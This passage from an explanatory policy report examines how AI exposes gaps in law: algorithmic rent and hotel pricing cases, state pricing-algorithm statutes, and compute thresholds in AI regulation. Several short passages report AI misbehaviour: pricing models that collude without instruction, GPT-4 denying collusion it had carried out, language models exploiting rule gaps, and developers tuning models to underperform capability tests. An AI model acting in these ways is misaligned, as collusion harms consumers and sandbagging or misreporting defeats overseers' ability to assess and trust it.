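Under the settlement, RealPage can still use the rents that landlords advertise to make recommendations. This puts landlords back in roughly the position of the petrol stations, whose owners can see each other's posted prices but not each other's accounts. If software can keep prices high using only public information, as it did in the experiments, the settlement's limits won't prevent that.

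*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that in May the government was still defending the settlement in court against criticism from a group that wants stronger enforcement. In July the Justice Department described the RealPage judgment as "entered" in a text on another settlement, which suggests that the judge had approved it by then.

Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, settled with the federal government in July 2026 on stricter terms. It may not use software that sets rents using other companies' non-public data or that was trained on such data, however old the data is. It also may not combine data from different owners, even if all the owners are its clients.

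Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports that a Tennessee judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) dates the approval to October 2026. Other landlords have settled with public authorities. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026)), and two landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia $9.3 million (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

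These settlements show what the government considers illegal, and landlords may change their software because of them. But the landlords in the renters' case denied wrongdoing, and a settlement doesn't establish that using the software broke the law.

### Gibson v. Cendyn and shared software without shared data

Hotel guests in Las Vegas made a similar claim with less success. They said that room rates rose because several competing hotels had licensed pricing software from Cendyn. They didn't claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another, and the hotels could reject its recommendations.

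The Ninth Circuit rejected the guests' claim in August 2025. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) held for the court that competing hotels' independent purchases of licenses for the same software were not enough to support a claim under Section 1. MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025) quotes the court's reasoning that Section 1 requires "a causal link" between the agreement and a restraint of trade. The hotels had agreements with Cendyn, but nothing in the terms or operation of those licenses restrained how the hotels competed.

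By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with each other, so the court didn't decide what evidence would prove such a conspiracy. The ruling is consistent with the RealPage case because the landlords there allegedly pooled private data. But it does mean that showing that many rivals bought the same program and their prices rose isn't enough to prove a violation, at least in the nine western states the court covers.

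European law may be stricter when a vendor openly proposes a common policy. In the *Eturas* case, the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about capping online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it or had other evidence in their defense. Software that recommends high prices without announcing a common policy gives its users no such message to reject.

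### The California and New York laws

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, amends the state's antitrust law to cover a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method, including software, that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other commercial terms. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. The law doesn't distinguish between public and private data.

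AB 325 still requires an agreement in most cases but adds coercion as an alternative. It also makes suing easier, because people who allege a conspiracy no longer need to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But a landlord who uses shared software without joining a conspiracy or coercing anyone doesn't break the new law.

New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It treats the use of certain rent-setting software as a violation of the state's antitrust law. It applies to software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms. CRE Daily's *Rent Pricing Lawsuit Faces New York Challenge* reports that the ban on pooling data applies "regardless of data type". Software that follows the federal settlement by using only public data from competitors could therefore still be illegal in New York.

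RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, which took effect the following month. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) reports RealPage's argument that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice and analysis. New York's attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, and Multifamily Dive quotes her argument that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much higher rents than a competitive market would allow.

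RealPage's First Amendment argument would be weak against a ban on conspiracies, because the amendment doesn't protect people who fix prices by talking. It is stronger against a ban that covers recommendations based on advertised rents, since a human adviser could read the same advertisements and suggest the same rent. New York's law covers public data, which closes a gap in the federal settlement but also gives RealPage its best argument against the law.

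### Separate programs with no shared vendor

Suppose two shops build their own pricing programs, neither shares private data, and both programs learn that undercutting isn't profitable. The table shows how the American rules would probably apply to this case and to shared software.

| Rule | Shared software with private data | Shared software with public data | Separate programs |
|---|---|---|---|
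| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes, on the government's theory | Only with proof of an agreement that restrains competition | No |
| RealPage settlement | Yes, but only for RealPage | Mostly no | No |
| California's AB 325 | With a conspiracy or coercion | With a conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York's rent law | Yes, for housing | Yes, for housing | Probably not |

Of these laws, New York's is the most likely to apply, though only to landlords. A court could decide that a landlord's own program "collects" data from competitors when it reads their advertisements. But lawmakers aimed the statute at software that coordinates several landlords, so a court might well reject that reading.

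California's definition of a "common pricing algorithm" might cover a language model that separate sellers use. If two shops both ask GPT-5.2 for prices and give it each other's advertised prices, they may be using a common pricing algorithm without knowing it. That still wouldn't break the law without a conspiracy or coercion.

The Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to act against "unfair methods of competition", and using it doesn't always require an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned the commission's attempt to use this power against parallel pricing practices among makers of gasoline additives. The court wanted a clearer standard for telling unfair conduct from ordinary business.

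Software could make such a standard easier to apply. Calvano and colleagues suggest that officials obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated version of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. They could make a simulated rival cut its price and see whether the program punishes the cut by lowering its own. However, a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does. An investigator would therefore have to check whether the programs then return to the high price together, as they did within a few periods in the experiment. Even that isn't conclusive, because competitive sellers also raise their prices when a rival's sale ends.

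Officials could instead require companies to tell their pricing agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that language models respond to such instructions. But Fish and colleagues found that small changes in innocent-looking instructions also move prices, so a company could include the required sentence and still get high prices because of the rest of the prompt. Fish and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it wouldn't, although it had kept prices high in their experiment. A seller who checked by asking the same question would have no reason to suspect a problem. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But under Section 1, a company whose model learned to keep prices high on its own hasn't made the agreement the law forbids.

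## AI laws that identify powerful models by training compute

Several recent laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to identify the most dangerous AI models. Lawmakers rely on compute because it is easier to count, while there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. These laws therefore depend on how a model is trained, and developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less compute.

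### The thresholds

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model poses this risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which Recital 111, in the preamble, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

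Providers can contest the presumption. Article 52 requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. They can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

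President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the general threshold ten times higher, telling companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. These thresholds were meant to apply only until the Department of Commerce chose better criteria, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

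California kept the larger threshold in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses nearly the same definition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, then signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act does not treat companies that only use or build on other developers' models as frontier developers. Frontier developers must publish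 a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Developer must report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force since January 2026 |
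| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force from January 2027 |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips, but it can't test the finished model until later. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers using it the most suitable approach at present.

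Compute also used to predict capability well. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind fitted the prediction error of language models, L, to the formula

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and E, A and B are constants. Error falls as either N or D grows, and raising either one takes more compute. If every developer uses similar methods and data, the one with the most compute should therefore get the best model. But the constants describe one way of training. Better methods or better data change them, and the same compute then produces a smaller error.

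Training with large amounts of compute was also expensive, so a compute threshold spared small companies and universities. According to an undated European Commission page, training a model at the EU threshold cost tens of millions of euros or dollars, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

### Counting the operations

For most language models,

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

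Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter count N includes only the active ones.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The total is

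6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is 10% below the EU line and about a tenth of the American one. At 17 trillion tokens it would be over the EU line. A developer that wanted to avoid the presumption could stop at 16 trillion, probably with little loss of quality, as long as its later fine-tuning also fitted under the limit.

One of the Commission's examples follows the same rule. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, as in another example, where a model was trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so at half that speed the run would take 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the Commission's figure of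 6.5 × 10^23.

Run-time compute, which a trained model uses each time it answers, doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. A model needs about 2 × N operations for each token it generates, so the model in the example needs about 2 × 10^11 per token and 10^14 for a 500-token answer. If it instead makes 64 separate attempts and reasons for 50,000 tokens in each, the total is about 6.4 × 10^17, or 6,400 times as much. The extra compute can let the model solve a hard problem it would otherwise fail, without changing its legal status.

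Recital 111 counts only activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and the American definitions refer to training, so neither covers compute used at run time. A test that has to work before release can hardly include it, because the developer can't know how much compute users will later let the model use. Even 6.4 × 10^17 operations is less than a ten-millionth of the training total, so adding it would barely change the count. To account for run-time compute, a regulator has to test what the model can do when given plenty of it.

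### Why less compute now buys more capability

Better algorithms are the oldest reason a powerful model can fall below a compute threshold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, 32 months before the Commission could enforce the threshold. If the eight-month estimate still held, compute needs would have halved four times in that period, and a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would take about 6 × 10^23. With a halving time of 14 months, it would take about 2 × 10^24, which is still well under the threshold. These figures are only a rough guide because the estimate comes from models released up to 2023.

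A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose a company has a model with 500 billion active parameters that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company has this model write a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 10^24 FLOP. It then uses them in training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Recital 111, compute used to generate synthetic data counts, so the small model's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The recital does not clearly include the compute used to train the large model, even though much of the small model's ability came from that model.

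According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the December 2025 text of New York's law also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law dropped this provision when it adopted California's definition.

The third reason is the use of more run-time compute. This often accompanies reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and the training process rewards correct answers. The model learns to reason at length before answering, so a modest amount of extra training makes run-time compute much more useful.

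### Models below the line

Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out five months apart in 2024. Both have open weights, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The table applies the rule of thumb to them and to two Chinese open-weight models from 2025, using the sizes their developers published.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
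|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Only Llama exceeds the EU AI Act's compute threshold, so the Act presumes that Llama poses systemic risk but does not presume this of DeepSeek's V3. V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, yet DeepSeek reported that it nearly matched Llama on a broad test of knowledge called MMLU (88.5% against 88.6%) and beat it on a set of mathematics problems (90.2% against 73.8%).

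In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, about the same as OpenAI's o1, released the month before. DeepSeek also described an experimental version, R1-Zero, whose results show the effects of training and run-time compute separately. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question then raised it to 86.7% without further training. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, about 5% of what it had reported for V3.

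The European Commission says that under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If cost is a fair guide to compute here, that 5% is far below the limit, so another company could have turned V3 into R1 without becoming responsible for it as a provider.

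Distillation worked on even smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on R1's answers, and it scored 55.5% on the same competition. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model for much of 2024, scored 9.3%. Part of that difference comes from run-time compute, because the small model wrote out long chains of reasoning and GPT-4o didn't. Competition mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well, since a program can check the answers. The small model was not better than GPT-4o at most other tasks.

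The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched the best performance of any model from about a year earlier. It also estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. So even within one company, a model trained with more compute isn't always more capable.

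These comparisons rely on benchmarks, and developers may tune a model to do well on them. They also don't show that compute has stopped mattering. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Kimi K2 scored 65.8%, better than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 54.6% but behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at about 73%. The companies with the most chips can use every gain in efficiency to train even better models. There is strong evidence that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match the best models from about a year earlier, but much weaker evidence that it can match the best models of its own time on every task.

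Most of these developers probably weren't trying to avoid a European threshold. Smaller models are cheaper to run, and American export controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy. In earlier cases, such as a company that sells clothing searches where face recognition is banned, people acted with the rule in mind, but a compute threshold can stop covering powerful models simply because developers cut costs.

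The developer of a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still has some duties under the Act, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. But if the model is truly open source, the developer is also exempt from most documentation duties. A capable open-weight model can therefore receive very little oversight, even though its developer can't withdraw it after release.

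### The case for keeping a threshold

Under the EU Act and the two state laws, compute thresholds only determine which developers have to examine their models and report on them. They don't ban any model. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, with other evidence deciding what a developer has to do. A filter can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a ban, since a harmless model above the threshold only creates some paperwork for its developer. This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds cover too much. It is a weaker defense when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because nobody is then required to examine them.

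Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic risk whatever its training compute, and its provider must notify the Commission. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. But a developer whose model falls below that threshold has little reason to run the tests that would show the model has high-impact capabilities.

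The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* begin with the number of parameters, the data, the training compute and the types of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. DeepSeek's R1 attracted millions of users within weeks, so the Commission could have considered the model's reach even though its compute was low. A provider can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. However, designation works one model at a time and depends on officials noticing the right model early enough.

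California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year starting in 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### Which way to move the number

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold without a new statute, a power known as delegated updating. The Commission "shall" do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states on updating the threshold that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

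By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included reviewing the compute threshold but not working on the other criteria for systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) attributes this to an internal note seen by the news service MLex. These priorities are odd if the main problem is that compute has become a worse guide to capability, since the Commission would need the other criteria to deal with a capable model below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to updating it. The AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

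The delay may reflect uncertainty about whether the threshold should go up or down. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a threshold meant to identify those models has to rise as companies buy more chips and the largest training runs grow. But if the concern is a fixed danger, such as a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for that ability every year. The recital lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for adjustment, though the first favors a lower threshold and the second a higher one.

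No single compute threshold can cover models like R1 and also spare harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would free many ordinary models from the extra duties, as France and Germany wanted, but would leave models like R1 even further below it. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover all the models in the table, along with many harmless ones. The lower threshold is easier to defend when providers can rebut the presumption quickly and cheaply, but the Commission would then have to process far more notifications.

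### Testing the model or regulating the developer

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) question whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk. They expect distillation, fine-tuning and small specialized models to make compute a poorer proxy for risk, and ask the European Commission's AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though the think tank that published the paper says they had no responsibility for its contents.

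The obvious replacement is to test capabilities directly. The Commission says in its guidelines that it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its current threshold for that lower category is an indicative 10^23 FLOP, but a model's abilities can already override it. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, while a model below the threshold can be general-purpose if it competently does many different tasks.

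Wang and colleagues dislike technical proxies, but they also explain why tests are hard to use instead. An evaluator can check a program that screens loan applications by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. A general-purpose model has no single job, so its evaluators choose sample tasks, which often don't resemble the work people later give it. The result also depends on how hard the evaluators try, as R1-Zero's jump from 71.0% to 86.7% illustrates. And somebody must decide which of the thousands of models released each year are worth testing, which again requires a filter that is easy to apply.

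In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the developer as a whole, with a trigger such as its total spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks arise from how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models or what it does with them internally before release. These risks remain even if its newest model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train instead of 1.1 × 10^25. A company over the spending threshold would also have to account for its distilled models.

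Regulating AI companies based on how much they spend works best while dangerous models come only from companies that spend heavily. Such a law would miss a small firm that builds something dangerous on top of a free open-weight model, and a company might avoid the law by splitting its spending among affiliates unless the law counted them together. It could also burden a large company whose research is harmless.

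The state laws already include part of this idea. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives the threshold as $500 million a year, the same as California's.

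Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, and a revenue test exempts companies that can't afford a compliance department. But revenue doesn't measure what a company can build. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $50 million in sales would be large under a spending test and small under a revenue test. Both state laws also apply the revenue test only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so adding revenue to the definition doesn't bring in any model that the compute threshold misses. A company with $10 billion in revenue and an excellent model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside both laws.

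## What the seven cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. Sexual imagery has two rows because legislators could rewrite the rules for images of adults, while the First Amendment limits what they can do about images of children who don't exist.

| Case | What the rule named | What AI substitutes | Did the gap exist before AI? | Who responded | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
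| Tracking people | A face | Clothing, hair and build | Yes, but using it took too much labor | Oakland's council, for build but probably not clothing | Oakland acted four years before the press reported on Track |
| Sensitive facts | Listed facts, such as religion or health | Deductions from purchases, posts and locations | Yes | The EU's Court of Justice and some US states | About four years from the start of the GDPR to the first ruling |
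| Political ads | Payment, broadcasting or a period before an election | Cheap, realistic video, posted free or early | Yes | More than 30 states, and the FEC in part | Texas acted in 2019, the FEC in 2024 |
| Intimate images of adults | A real photograph | A generated image | Yes, through photo editing | State legislatures, then Congress | Six years from Virginia's change to the federal law |
| Sexual images of children | A real child | A generated image | Yes | Congress, within limits set by the courts | Congress replied in 2003, but two appeals courts still protect possession at home |
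| Robocalls | A number generator or an artificial voice | Stored lists and chatbots that send texts | Yes | The FCC, for cloned voices | Under three weeks after the fake Biden calls |
| Pricing | An agreement | Shared software, or programs that learn separately | Yes, mostly in markets with few sellers | The Justice Department, California and New York | 15 months from the federal lawsuit to the RealPage settlement |
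| Powerful AI models | Training compute | Better algorithms, distillation and run-time compute | No, because the rule was about AI from the start | Nobody has changed the EU threshold | Still unchanged 18 months after DeepSeek released R1 |

The times in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because each is counted from a different event. The FCC's three weeks are counted from a scandal, while the Justice Department's 15 months are counted from its own lawsuit, filed when landlords were already using the software. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the delay between a new AI capability and legislation about it as one of the most consequential unknowns in the field.

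### Which part of the rule fails

In the tracking and privacy cases, AI replaces a restricted input with an unrestricted one. Software can track a person by their coat instead of their face, or infer an illness from their purchases instead of a questionnaire. Lawmakers can add to the list of restricted inputs, but they have to think of each one, and Oakland added the body but not clothing.

The laws on sexual images and cartels require a fact that AI makes unnecessary, such as a real victim or an agreement between competitors. To fix this, lawmakers would have to drop the requirement rather than add items to a list, but the requirement usually has another purpose too. Requiring an agreement, for example, protects a shopkeeper who only reads a rival's price tags. The robocall voice rule instead applies when a human speaker is missing, so replacing sales staff with AI voices brings calls under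 it. This is partly why the FCC could deal with voice cloning without a new statute.

Campaign rules often fail because the event that would trigger them never happens. A video may be exactly what legislators were worried about, but nobody paid to promote it, or it came out 31 days before the election instead of 30. By contrast, the problem with compute thresholds is that the number of operations, which developers can still count accurately, has become a worse guide to what a model can do.

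Some cases belong in two of these groups. Payment triggers the rule on internet ads, but it also no longer tracks organized efforts to reach voters. Under the robocall statute, a stored list can substitute for a number generator, and a text message lacks the audible voice that another of the rules requires. The pricing case changed groups when the government settled with RealPage. The Sherman Act depends on an agreement, but the settlement mostly restricts inputs, so landlords now have a reason to look for substitute inputs such as advertised rents.

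*Recurring Dilemmas*, by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), sorts the problems that follow technological change differently. A new technology may need a law of its own, it may be unclear how an old law applies, the old law may cover too much or too little, or its justification may have disappeared. Most of the seven cases involve laws that cover too little, but the disputes over whether a text is a "telephone call" and whether body size is biometric data are about unclear laws. A court can settle what an unclear word means, while a clear rule that leaves something out usually needs a legislature to change it.

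### Deliberate and accidental gaps

Bennett Moses also separates lawyers who look for tax loopholes from inventors whose work upsets the law by accident. The engineers who built railroads weren't trying to escape highway law. Track is the clearest deliberate case of the seven, since Veritone's chief executive described limits on face tracking as the product's starting point. But police don't need AI to get around a ban. According to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), some officers ask colleagues in other jurisdictions to run the face search for them.

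Most of the other gaps could arise without anyone trying to avoid a rule. Telemarketers had sufficient commercial reasons to switch to stored lists, as DeepSeek did to train its models cheaply. The pricing programs in the experiments kept prices high without being told to collude. The political ads are harder to classify. The Republican committee boasted that its Schumer video had cost nothing to spread, but that doesn't show it chose a free post to avoid a disclaimer.

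How long a repair lasts depends partly on motive, because people who wanted to get around the old rule will study the new one. In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, law professor Orin Kerr says that if the need for a warrant depended on how many license-plate cameras a town had, police would have an incentive to stay just under the limit. Looking for gaps may also get easier. ThePrint's *AI has learnt a new trick* (2026) reports a study in which language models found and exploited gaps in rules without being explicitly told to. An accidental gap might stay closed for longer, but compute thresholds are an exception, because competition keeps pushing down the cost of training wherever lawmakers set the threshold.

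Constitutional rights prevent legislatures from closing some of the gaps. Under the Seventh Circuit's reading of *Stanley*, Congress can't punish someone merely for keeping obscene images of nonexistent children at home. The First Amendment also protects many false statements about politicians, and RealPage is using it to challenge New York's rent law. Describing reliance on such a right as avoidance would be misleading, because the limit on the legislature is part of the law.

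### Scope, exemptions and categories

*Red Teaming AI Policy* groups ways around the EU AI Act by whether they involve the law's scope, exemptions or categories. It includes only those that are lawful, defeat the law's purpose and make economic sense. One of its examples from other fields is Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from whaling limits.

Several of the seven cases fit this scheme well. Clothing searches and stored-list dialing fall outside a rule's scope. The Schumer video fell under the internet exemption from the electioneering rule. A model trained with less than 10^25 operations generally falls into a more lightly regulated category. Most inferred data would have done the same if the EU had limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive fact.

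*Red Teaming AI Policy* discusses small and distilled models as ways to stay below the compute threshold. It adds that developers could spread training over many devices, which makes the operations hard to count. If capability tests replaced the compute threshold, developers could still get around the rule by choosing tests on which their models do badly or by tuning a model to underperform. The paper compares such tuning to the devices Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during testing.

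The taxonomy fits three of the gaps less well:

- **Cheap training.** None of its three tests asks what a company intended, so a model that is small because chips were scarce could count in the same way as one that a developer shrank to escape the Act.
- **Texts to people on the do-not-call registry.** The sender may still be breaking the rule even where the Seventh Circuit has held that recipients can't sue. That would be evasion with little risk of a penalty, not avoidance.
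- **Possession at home.** This involves an individual using a constitutional right, not a company saving on compliance.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* also concedes that loopholes can lead to socially useful innovation. The edited mushroom that escaped the American crop rules may be an example, if it was as harmless as an ordinary one.

### New abilities, lower costs and larger scale

In most of the seven cases, AI mainly made an existing activity easier. People could already follow a suspect through hours of footage, work out who wrote an anonymous post, or fake a photograph, but they seldom did because it took too much time or skill. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls such barriers "latent structural constraints". A latent constraint protects people only because an activity happens to be difficult, unlike a fence, which openly keeps people out. One of Surden's examples is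 the difficulty of collecting and analyzing scattered information, which long protected anonymity.

Larger scale usually follows from lower cost, but it can change the kind of harm as well as the amount. A detective who spends a week tracing one robber through video intrudes on a few people. If a department can trace anyone who attends a protest, people may stay away from protests, even if no officer ever looks them up.

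AI comes closest to adding a new ability in robocalls and pricing. Earlier machines could play a recording to thousands of people, but they couldn't answer their questions. Human sellers could sometimes keep prices high without talking to each other, but in early experiments they almost never did when there were four of them. The Q-learning programs partly managed it even with four sellers. Image generators, and language models that guess personal traits, are somewhere in between, because older software could do some of the same work with far more effort.

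Training compute fits this comparison less neatly, because AI developers found cheaper ways to build the models the old rule was about, rather than giving someone else a cheaper way around it.

### Are these old loopholes with a new label?

Six of the seven cases involve a gap that existed before AI, so a skeptic could say that AI is only a new label for old loopholes. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, supports part of this objection. It reviewed 28 common concerns about AI and concluded that most didn't need AI-specific regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that legislating early has its own drawbacks, such as biased enforcement and the risk that companies will capture their regulator.

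Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, published by Brookings, describes a review of academic literature that found 50 existing or expected gaps in American regulation due to AI. Only 12% were novel problems that required government action of their own. In 42% it was unclear how existing rules applied, in 26% the rules covered too much or too little, and in 20% AI made them obsolete. Gutierrez concluded that existing policy could cope fairly well. But the newest articles in the review date from February 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. The percentages also give every gap the same weight, however many people it affects.

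The objection is stronger where more of the problem would remain without AI. The dialer rule would be just as useless, because callers can escape it with a simple database. Unpaid political posts would still reach millions, although fewer would contain a convincing fake. The objection is therefore right about the dialer rule and mostly right about payment. It is much weaker for tracking, because a police department without the software would have to go back to reviewing video by hand.

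The age of a gap also isn't a good reason to leave it open. In *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001), the economist David Friedman points out that technology can change how hard it is to break or enforce a rule, the facts that justify the rule, or the facts it assumes. If software makes high prices common without an agreement, for example, the wording of cartel law has the same gap as before, but one reason for tolerating it is gone.

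### How the repairs compare

| Repair by | Speed in these cases | Reach | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | From weeks to no action at all | Everyone the statute covers | A court that reads the statute differently, or a later change by the agency |
| Court | Usually years, and only if someone brings a case | From three American states to the whole EU | A higher court or, unless the ruling is constitutional, a new statute |
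| Legislature | From years before the problem became prominent to years after | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Repeal or a constitutional challenge |
| Settlement | 15 months for RealPage | Only those who sign | Expiry or a court's permission to change it |

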